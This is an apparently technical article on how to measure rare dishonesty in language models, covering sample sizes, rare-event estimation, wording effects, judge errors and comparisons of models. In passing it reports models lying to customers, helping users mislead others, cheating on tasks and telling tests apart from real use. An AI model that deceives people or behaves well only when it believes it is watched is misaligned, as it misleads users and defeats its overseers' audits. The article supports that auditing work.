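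Establishing why a model lies takes more work than establishing that it usually does. Suppose a model knows that a product failed its safety test, writes "If I mention the failure, we lose the sale", and then tells the customer that the product passed. The auditor draws 100 continuations that keep the sentence and finds 62 lies. In 100 others that never mention losing the sale, there are 58. The difference of 4 points has a standard error of 7, so the sentence's effect could be anywhere from lowering the lie rate by about 10 points to raising it by about 18. The auditor can report that the model usually lies from this point on, with or without the sentence, but not that it lied to protect the sale.

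Reading the reasoning more carefully is a poor substitute for these extra draws. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning traces from Gemma 3 27B with the decision cut off and guess the recommendation. It guessed correctly for 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. Blind guessing couldn't produce both scores on a balanced set, although they describe the second as no better than chance. When Gemini predicted deception, it was correct 95% of the time (53 out of 56), compared with 67% when it predicted honesty (97 out of 144). A visible move towards deception is therefore good evidence of a deceptive answer, but reasoning that looks balanced is weak evidence of an honest one.

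Resampling one disputed transcript takes less computation than resampling a whole audit. Continuing a 60-sentence trace 100 times from every sentence takes 6,000 continuations. Merrill and Srivastava sampled mainly where the rate changed most, using only 14 or 15 positions per trace, or about 700 continuations at 50 each. They report that estimates from 50 continuations differed from those based on 100 by 3.3 percentage points on average. This makes the method look a little more precise than it is, because the 50 came from the same 100. The standard error of a rate from 50 independent continuations can be as high as 7 percentage points.

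The auditor also needs the full text of the reasoning and a way to make the model continue from partway through it, which open-weight models allow. Without that access, an auditor can sample new answers from the original prompt and report how often the lie recurs, but should quote the model's stated reason without concluding that it caused the lie.

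## How many samples it takes to find rare dishonesty

An auditor can resample a lie only after finding one, and a small audit can easily miss a rare lie. If a model lies with probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, then k draws contain no lies with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing at least one lie is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model lies in 1% of its responses, 100 samples will contain one lie on average. But the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%, because some sets of 100 will contain two or three lies and others will contain none.

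The formula also shows what a clean result rules out. Suppose n draws contain no lies. The auditor can solve for the lie rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 300 draws contain no lies, the 95% upper bound on the lie rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

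| Lie rate | Draws for a 50% chance of seeing a lie | Draws for a 95% chance | Expected lies in a million answers | Expected lies in 2.5 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 100,000 | 250 million |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 100 | 250,000 |

ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). If the rate came from a test that pressures the model, the last column would overstate the daily number of lies, because most users don't pressure it.

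OpenAI measured some rates of dishonesty in ordinary use by having a model grade about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). In 322 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise. It misstated or invented the results of tools in 207, and falsely claimed to be working in the background in 8. An auditor reading randomly chosen answers would need about 930 for a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour, and about 36,000 for the same chance of seeing a false claim of background work.

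One example may not be enough for an auditor to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three.

### What a score of zero rules out

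*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on software development requests. In half the scenarios, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for example with a report that a failed deployment succeeded. The benchmark counts substantial help with such a request as "passive deception". Without added rewards or pressure, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of passive deception was 0.00%, while Kimi K2.6's was 99.17%.

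Claude's score is reported to two decimal places, but the test is less precise than that. The score comes from 120 responses to 60 scenarios in Chinese and English, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% (3/120). A model that helped with 1% of such requests would still score zero in 30% of audits this size.

Even the 2.5% bound is valid only if the 120 results are independent, but a model will often treat the Chinese and English versions of a scenario alike. If both versions always got the same verdict, there would be only 60 independent results and the bound would be about 5%. When the researchers added a reward to the same requests, Claude helped in one of 120 cases.

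The bound applies only to requests like these 60, which a language model drafted and the researchers selected. They are single messages rather than long projects, and they aren't a random sample of what software developers ask. The count of zero also excludes lies to the user. The other half of the benchmark tests for these by checking whether a model recognises that a task is impossible but presents it as achievable, which Claude did in 4 of 120 responses.

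The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the interface allowed it and otherwise used the default. Since Anthropic's recent Opus models reject a temperature of 0, Claude's result of zero probably comes from ordinary sampled answers, one per prompt. For the models that did run at temperature 0, checking a single greedy answer could miss lies that users would get in sampled answers.

### Repeating a prompt and trying new ones

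*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. Sampling one prompt repeatedly estimates that prompt's elicitation probability, while sampling once from each of many prompts estimates the average over the population the prompts come from.

Suppose 10,000 draws contain no lies. The upper bound on the lie rate is 0.03% whether the draws all came from one prompt or each came from a different prompt. With one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt, and the model might lie every time in response to another. With different prompts, the bound applies to the average lie rate across the population, so a few prompts could still produce a lie every time. Any single prompt in the test could also have a 50% lie rate and have produced a truthful answer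 by luck.

Testing only a model's greedy answer can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling finds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge that rated the answers, since it had 10,000 chances per request to make one.

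They also had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks to get around a refusal. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Sampling 10,000 answers to the original would have had about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one, while sampling 15 answers to that paraphrase would have had a 96% chance.

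Failures at ordinary tasks also tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small subset of inputs accounted for most failures. If lies cluster in the same way, an auditor who uses many different prompts is more likely to find the ones that elicit lies.

### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each prompt produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also use how close each prompt came, which lets them forecast failures that never appeared in the test. Their method has four steps:

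1. Measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test set.
2. Take the ten highest values, and note what share of the prompts reached each one.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

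This means that if p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor. For example, if the highest lie rate is about 0.1% (10^−3) among 100 prompts and 1% (10^−2) among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
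| 1,000 | −2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% (forecast) |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest rate among the 1,000 prompts were 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 13% to 4.4%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now old, mainly using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

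These errors would look smaller in an honesty audit that samples whole answers, because most of the probabilities here were for one exact sentence and were therefore tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 complete answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error.

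They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behaviour, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing a lie, users will almost certainly receive at least one, and about ten on average. With test sets of 1,000, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20.

The experiment closest to an honesty audit used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice. When no system prompt in the test set had made that choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

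Jones and colleagues didn't test lying, but an auditor could use each prompt's lie rate in the same way. Even after sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 100,000 in total, the auditor would see no lies from most prompts with lie rates well below 1%. With access to token probabilities, the auditor could compute the probability of a specific false answer, such as "Yes, it passed", without sampling, but this would miss the same lie worded differently.

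### Probabilities too small to sample

Some behaviours are so harmful that even one case in a billion matters. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) developed early methods for estimating probabilities this small. The methods were tested on tiny models with one to four layers, estimating how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on random text. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have found no cases.

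One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the alteration. If an input that triggers this output is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution, finding it counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is right on average, but the sampling still has to find a triggering input.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example. The main version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the chosen token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both approaches beat plain sampling.

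Neither could measure a lie rate. Wu and Hilton studied a single output token under greedy decoding, using random inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. A lie usually takes a whole sentence, and whether that sentence is a lie depends on the conversation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, kept the single tokens and tiny models but used multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Six steps with a 10% chance each, given the previous ones, have a combined probability of one in a million. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because it found no triggering input. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, since uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent, but it can still be preferable when underestimating a risk is much worse than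 overestimating it.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the adjusted model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two small models, although only on 20 leading questions for each. It requires access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies to only one prompt.

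Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate the probability of the rare outcome without the adjusted model. Their software pauses a set of partly written answers at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading towards that outcome and drops some of the others. It tracks how much probability each answer represents, so the estimate is still correct on average, though less precise, when the wrong answers are copied.

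Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only prompts and responses, so it can be used on commercial models. They used splitting to estimate how often artificial prompts made models produce extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. They warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. Applying the method to lies would require a score that rises as an answer gets closer to a lie, because splitting needs intermediate steps, which a verdict of "lie" or "no lie" doesn't provide.

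### When the audit leaves out the circumstance

All these methods can fail if a model lies only in a circumstance that the audit never presents.

| Method | Main assumptions | Likely result if the circumstance is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Draws are independent, and deployment prompts resemble test prompts | No lies, and a lower bound with every extra draw |
| Jones and colleagues' forecast | Deployment prompts resemble test prompts, and the tail continues smoothly | A forecast that misses the sudden jump in lying |
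| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | Users send the tested prompt, and the adjusted model produces the same kinds of lie | A good estimate for a prompt that doesn't trigger the lie |
| Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation | Rare internal states are combinations of common ones | An estimate with an unknown error |

Suppose a model knows that a product failed its safety test. It lies about this half the time when the customer says nobody will check the answer, and never otherwise. If one conversation in 1,000 includes such a remark, the overall lie rate is 0.05%. An auditor who samples 10,000 answers to prompts without the remark finds no lies and reports an upper bound of 0.03%, which is below the true rate. With 100,000 samples, the bound would fall to 0.003%, even further from the true rate.

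Sampling prompts from real conversations would help, but a sample of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of containing no such remark. If it contained none, the forecasting method would extrapolate from near misses on ordinary prompts, which carry no information about the remark's effect.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* shows that a model's rate of dishonesty can depend on circumstances. GPT-5.5 presented impossible tasks as achievable in 3 of 120 responses under neutral conditions. When the researchers added pressure, such as bad consequences for failure, it did so in 66 of 120. An auditor who had tested only neutral conditions would have reported a rate of 2.5% with an upper bound of about 6%, while the rate under pressure was 55%.

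Draws may also not be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the chance that a model completes a series of tasks without failure, but excludes long conversations and agents because earlier tasks affect later ones. If 1,000 truthful answers come from only ten long conversations, the auditor may have learned little more than that those ten conversations contained no lies. The upper bound on the share of conversations containing a lie is then 26%.

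The missing circumstance could be real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. If a model lied only when it believed a conversation was real, a traditional audit could find nothing however many samples it took. The study doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when tested.

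Wu and Hilton considered a similar case, a model that behaves well only during training. They suggested testing it on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything it might meet in deployment. That distribution would include the circumstance in which the model misbehaves, but the estimation method would still have to detect the misbehavior, and their experiments with single tokens were much simpler than that task.

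Williams and colleagues reuse real conversations. They keep each conversation up to a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 198 false statements about tools per 100,000 answers, close to the actual 207, although the previous model's rate had been only 65. The worst forecast was for how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers and an actual rate of 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service.

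Outside auditors can instead use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat. With 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source contains circumstances that arise only with a new model, such as access to a tool that earlier models lacked. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

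## How to divide an audit's samples and report the result

An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once each, 100 questions ten times each, or something in between. The choice affects how precisely the auditor can estimate the lie rate and whether they can tell which questions the lies are concentrated in.

### Questions and repeats

Let p_i be the probability that the model lies on question i in a single draw. If the auditor takes k draws, the share that are lies equals p_i plus a chance error with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. The choice of questions adds variation too, because another equally good set would have different lie rates. The two sources are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n independent questions divides the sum by n:

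variance of the estimated lie rate = (V_between + V_within/k) / n

V_between is the variance of p_i across questions, and V_within is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for test scores in general.

Models A and B from the earlier example both lie in 10% of draws. A always lies on 10 of 100 questions, and B lies 10% of the time on every question.

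| Model | V_between | V_within | Standard error, 100 questions, 1 draw each | Standard error, 100 questions, 10 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

With one draw per question, the auditor can't tell the models apart, since each gives about ten lies in 100 answers. The standard errors are also equal, because when every verdict is either "lie" or "no lie", V_between and V_within always add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall lie rate.

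Sampling a second answer to each question distinguishes A from B. A's two answers always get the same verdict, while B's get different verdicts on about 18 of the 100 questions. Half the share of questions with different verdicts estimates V_within, so the estimate for B is 0.18/2 = 0.09.

### When to add questions and when to add repeats

If adding a new question takes no more resources than drawing another answer to an existing one, the auditor should always add the question. Asking 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.9 points for both models, whereas asking 100 questions ten times each gives model A a standard error of 3.0 points.

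Questions for an honesty audit usually cost more than that. Someone has to write a scenario and check the facts, and the auditor then has to establish what the model believes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the number of draws per question that minimises the variance for a fixed budget:

k = sqrt((V_within × cost of a question) / (V_between × cost of a draw))

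Suppose a pilot with 100 questions and two draws each produces 20 lies in 200 answers, and the two verdicts differ on six questions. V_within is then 0.03, and V_between is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.03, or 0.06. If a new question costs as much as 50 draws, the best k is sqrt(0.03 × 50/0.06), or 5. The table shows what the auditor could buy for the cost of 10,000 draws.

| Draws per question | Questions | Standard error |
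|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 181 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 142 | 2.1 points |

The differences are small, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough.

Repeats added little precision in Zhou and colleagues' data. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same pass or fail result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They conclude that the main reason to repeat is to measure the two variances, for which two or three runs are enough. They also warn that V_within depends on the temperature, so an audit at a temperature of 1 could gain more from repeats.

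Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the variance. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding turns those below 50% into 0 and those above it into 1. V_within falls to 0, but V_between triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled draw. Repeats can no longer reduce it.

For one-word answers, Miller recommends using the model's token probabilities where they are available, because they give each question's lie rate without repeated draws.

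### Why pooling the draws makes error bars too small

If an auditor draws ten answers to each of 100 questions and treats them as 1,000 independent results, the standard error for model A is 0.9 percentage points instead of the correct 3.0. A's ten answers to a question always agree, so nine of them add no information. The auditor can avoid this error by calculating the share of lies for each question first, then calculating the standard error from those 100 shares.

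Zhou and colleagues found that pooling made confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. For claims about the same 99 problems, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty to those claims. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to make a claim about the questions tested or about similar questions. If model A lies on 10 of 100 questions, that count has no sampling error as a claim about those 100, but the claim that it lies on 10% of similar questions has a standard error of 3 points.

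Related questions cause the same problem as repeated draws. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions, such as translations of one problem, made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large on three tests of ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for such groups by bootstrapping, or recalculating the result many times from random resamples of the data. It resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because the paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

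The same applies to the rule of three. If ten draws on each of 100 questions contain no lies, the safe bound for a model like A is 3/100, not 3/1,000.

### Wording as a further level

The wording of a question can matter more than the random choice of tokens. If the auditor writes m wordings of each question and takes k draws from each wording, the formula gains a term:

variance = (V_question + V_wording/m + V_within/(m × k)) / n

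For a fixed number of draws per question, the last term stays the same however the auditor divides the draws among wordings. The middle term is smallest when every draw uses a new wording. But the auditor still needs a second draw for some wordings to separate the effect of wording from chance.

The formula assumes that each question has its own set of wordings. If all the questions share one system prompt, the prompt's effect is the same throughout the audit, so adding questions won't average it out. The auditor has to vary the system prompt as well.

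*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), by Solomon Messing, splits the variance in a similar way. However, it treats temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method as fixed choices whose effects the researcher should report alongside the main estimate. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

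Libert and colleagues at the Aithos Research Foundation measured the effect of wording in the insider-trading scenario the foundation had used to study temperature. They changed details that should make no moral difference: the names of the AI, its manager, the company and the traded stock, the formatting, the tool names, and the phrasing of the messages. They ran 300 draws of each variant at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on the company name. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B.

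Chance can't explain gaps of this size. A rate from 300 draws has a standard error of at most 2.9 points. With about 30 variants per model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would average about 12 points at most if the true rates were all equal. Rephrasing the messages generally had a larger effect than changing a name. The experiment measured illegal trading, and lie rates may be more or less sensitive to wording than trading rates are.

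Smaller differences between wordings may be partly noise. In their main study, which used three new dilemmas, Libert and colleagues subtracted the expected noise:

variance due to wording = s² − r(1 − r)/k

Here s² is the observed variance between the rates for different wordings, r is their average, and k is the number of draws per wording. A negative result is set to zero. Suppose five wordings give rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, so the observed variance is 0.025. With 100 draws per wording, noise accounts for 0.0024 of that variance, leaving a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings. With only ten draws per wording, noise accounts for 0.024 and the standard deviation falls to 3 points, so the same five rates can indicate a large effect of wording or almost none.

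The main study used five paraphrases of each dilemma at five levels of severity, with 100 draws per combination. For eight of nine models, rewording a dilemma without changing its severity moved the rate of the measured action by more than 50 percentage points on at least one dilemma. The largest shift was 99 points.

### How many wordings are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a method for choosing the number of wordings:

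1. Set a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest 1 percentage point and 90%.
2. Define which changes keep the meaning, such as paraphrased instructions, different spacing or a new order of examples.
3. Run a cheap reference model on a large set of variants (they used 100). Then draw random subsets of each size, and find the smallest size at which nearly all subsets give an average and a variance within the margin of the full set's.
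4. Test every model on that number of variants, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

They tried this on tests of knowledge and reasoning with models from 2024 and 2025. The number of variants needed depended on both the test and the model. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as the larger Llama 3.3 70B did, so they suggest using small models to choose the number for large ones.

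The method makes subsets look somewhat more reliable than they are, because it compares each one with the 100 variants it came from. A subset of 99 would match almost perfectly even if 100 were too few. In an honesty audit, it is also risky to use a small reference model instead of running a pilot with the audited model, because a wording that has no effect on one model may completely change another's behaviour.

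A margin of 1 point is too strict for a single scenario. If the standard deviation between wordings is 15 points, the auditor would need about 600 wordings to have a 90% chance of coming within 1 point of the average. About 25 would be enough for a margin of 5 points. An audit with many scenarios needs far fewer wordings of each, because the differences between wordings partly cancel out across scenarios.

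### Correcting for the judge

More draws don't correct a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model lies in 2% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of the lies but also flags 3% of honest answers. It will report a lie rate of

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.047

or 4.7%. More than 60% of the flagged answers are honest, because honest answers are so much more common. An audit with a million draws would still report 4.7%.

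If the auditor knows both error rates, a correction from medical testing recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), which is 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and estimates the error rates from answers that people have labelled.

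When lies are rare, the corrected lie rate is very sensitive to the estimated false-flag rate. If the auditor estimated the false-flag rate at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected lie rate would be 3.1%. At 4% it would be 0.9%, and at 5% it would be negative. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty from the labelled set in the confidence interval.

With 5,000 independent answers and a labelled set of 200 honest answers and 50 lies, their formula gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the 2% estimate. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 200 labelled honest answers. Labelling 2,000 honest answers would cut it to about 0.6 points, while labelling more lies would hardly help. If the audit includes repeated draws, the auditor has to replace the part of the formula that treats answers as independent.

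A regulator may only need to know whether the lie rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this directly by adjusting the limit for the judge's errors. With the same judge, a true lie rate of 5% would appear as 7.35%, so a model held to a 5% limit passes only if its reported rate is below 7.35% by a margin that covers the sampling error in both sets of answers.

The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies every error in the other figures.

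A judge can also be better at grading one model than another. In a test where judges had to recognise correct answers to biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

The same could happen with lies. Suppose model X lies in 3% of answers and model Y in 2%, and the judge catches 90% of each model's lies. The judge also flags 1% of X's honest answers but 5% of Y's, perhaps because Y's answers are longer and more hedged. If the auditor labels only X's answers and uses the resulting error rates for both models, the corrected lie rates are 3% for X and 6.4% for Y. Labelling a sample from each model avoids this.

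### Comparing two models

To find out which of two models lies more, an auditor should give both the same questions and compare them question by question. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive if the models tend to lie on the same questions, and subtracting it makes the comparison more precise.

For example, suppose an old version of a model lies on 50 of 500 questions and a new version lies on 35, with one draw per question. Treating these as separate audits gives a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 1.8, which could easily be chance. But if both versions lie on the same 30 questions, only the old one lies on another 20, and only the new one lies on 5 others, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.0 point, so the improvement is very probably real.

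Using the same seed for both models doesn't pair their draws in this way. The models assign different probabilities to the tokens, so the same random number can select a false continuation from one model and a true one from the other. Once their texts differ, the same random number no longer applies to the same choice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that fixing the seed works only with exactly the same model. Miller likewise treats the chance errors of two models as uncorrelated, so the covariance between the models' scores comes only from the questions.

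Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison of two models on the same questions than in an audit of one model. Wang analysed results from many ability tests and found that random draws usually contributed more to the variance of the paired difference than the choice of questions did. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repeats add little, because they measured single models at a low temperature, where variation in question difficulty dominates. Much of that variation cancels when two models answer the same questions.

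In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect was about 11 points without pairing or repeats, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeats. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so an honesty auditor should check the balance in a pilot.

### Repeated runs of agents

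Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents 60,000 times for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks. A combination's best and worst scores across the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

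Ordinary sampling error would produce gaps of roughly this size. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can reach 2.2 points, and the best and worst of ten runs typically differ by about three standard deviations. Bjarnason and colleagues are still right to warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be due to chance.

Results for individual tasks varied much more. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time, so the agent reliably solved some tasks, consistently failed others and was inconsistent on the rest. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in five runs of one coding agent. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out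 of 100, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. An agent's average lie rate could be just as steady while its behaviour in particular situations changed from run to run.

Some agent tests are much noisier. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that differences between agent configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores when it included runs that fell short of a minimum standard. Averaging five runs per configuration would raise that share to about 76%, by the usual formula. The paper also warns that leaving out unfinished runs can change the ranking, since some configurations finish more often than others. Unfinished runs can also affect the lie rate, because an agent that crashes before it reports its results cannot misreport them, so the auditor should publish the completion rate next to the lie rate.

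### How evaluators report their results

Publications differ in how much they report about uncertainty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the number of prompts in its honesty test and a 95% confidence interval. Wu and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals for their deception scores and show how often each model changed its answer when they rephrased a question. Strong models such as o4-mini hardly ever changed their answers, while the answers of weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 were closer to an even split.

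The AI security company Gray Swan publishes results on a related behaviour, cheating on ordinary tasks. The overview of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's cheating rate as an average over 25 scenarios, without error bars. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. It could have cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or very occasionally in all 25. In the first case, the standard error for a claim about cheating in general would also be 0.8 points, so the 0.3-point gap between this model and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, would be very weak evidence that Astra generally cheats less.

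With 25 scenarios, running each one more times improves precision only up to a point. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario, the unpaired standard error of this 10.6-point difference could be as high as 9.5 points. Publishing the results for each scenario would let readers compare the models scenario by scenario, which might give a much more precise estimate. The largest gaps are too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% is more than six standard errors above GPT-6.2 Astra's, even on the least favourable assumptions.

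The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cheating in tests of hacking ability. It adjusted its automated monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, but they are lower bounds only if there are fewer false alarms than missed cases. The judge in the earlier example missed 10% of lies, yet its false alarms pushed the measured lie rate to more than double the true rate.

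*最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 茄子 on the AISI tests, gives the counts behind the percentages. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). If the runs were independent, the standard error of this 1.5-point difference would be 2.2 points, so the data don't show which model cheats more. Readers can check this only if the evaluator publishes the number of runs.

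### A procedure for an honesty audit

1. State the claim, including the situations it covers, and choose the matching rule for combining draws. Fix the number of draws in advance, because an auditor who stops at the first lie will tend to overestimate the rate.
2. Match the deployed service. Use its system prompt, temperature, reasoning settings and tools, and take the wording of questions from real customers where possible.
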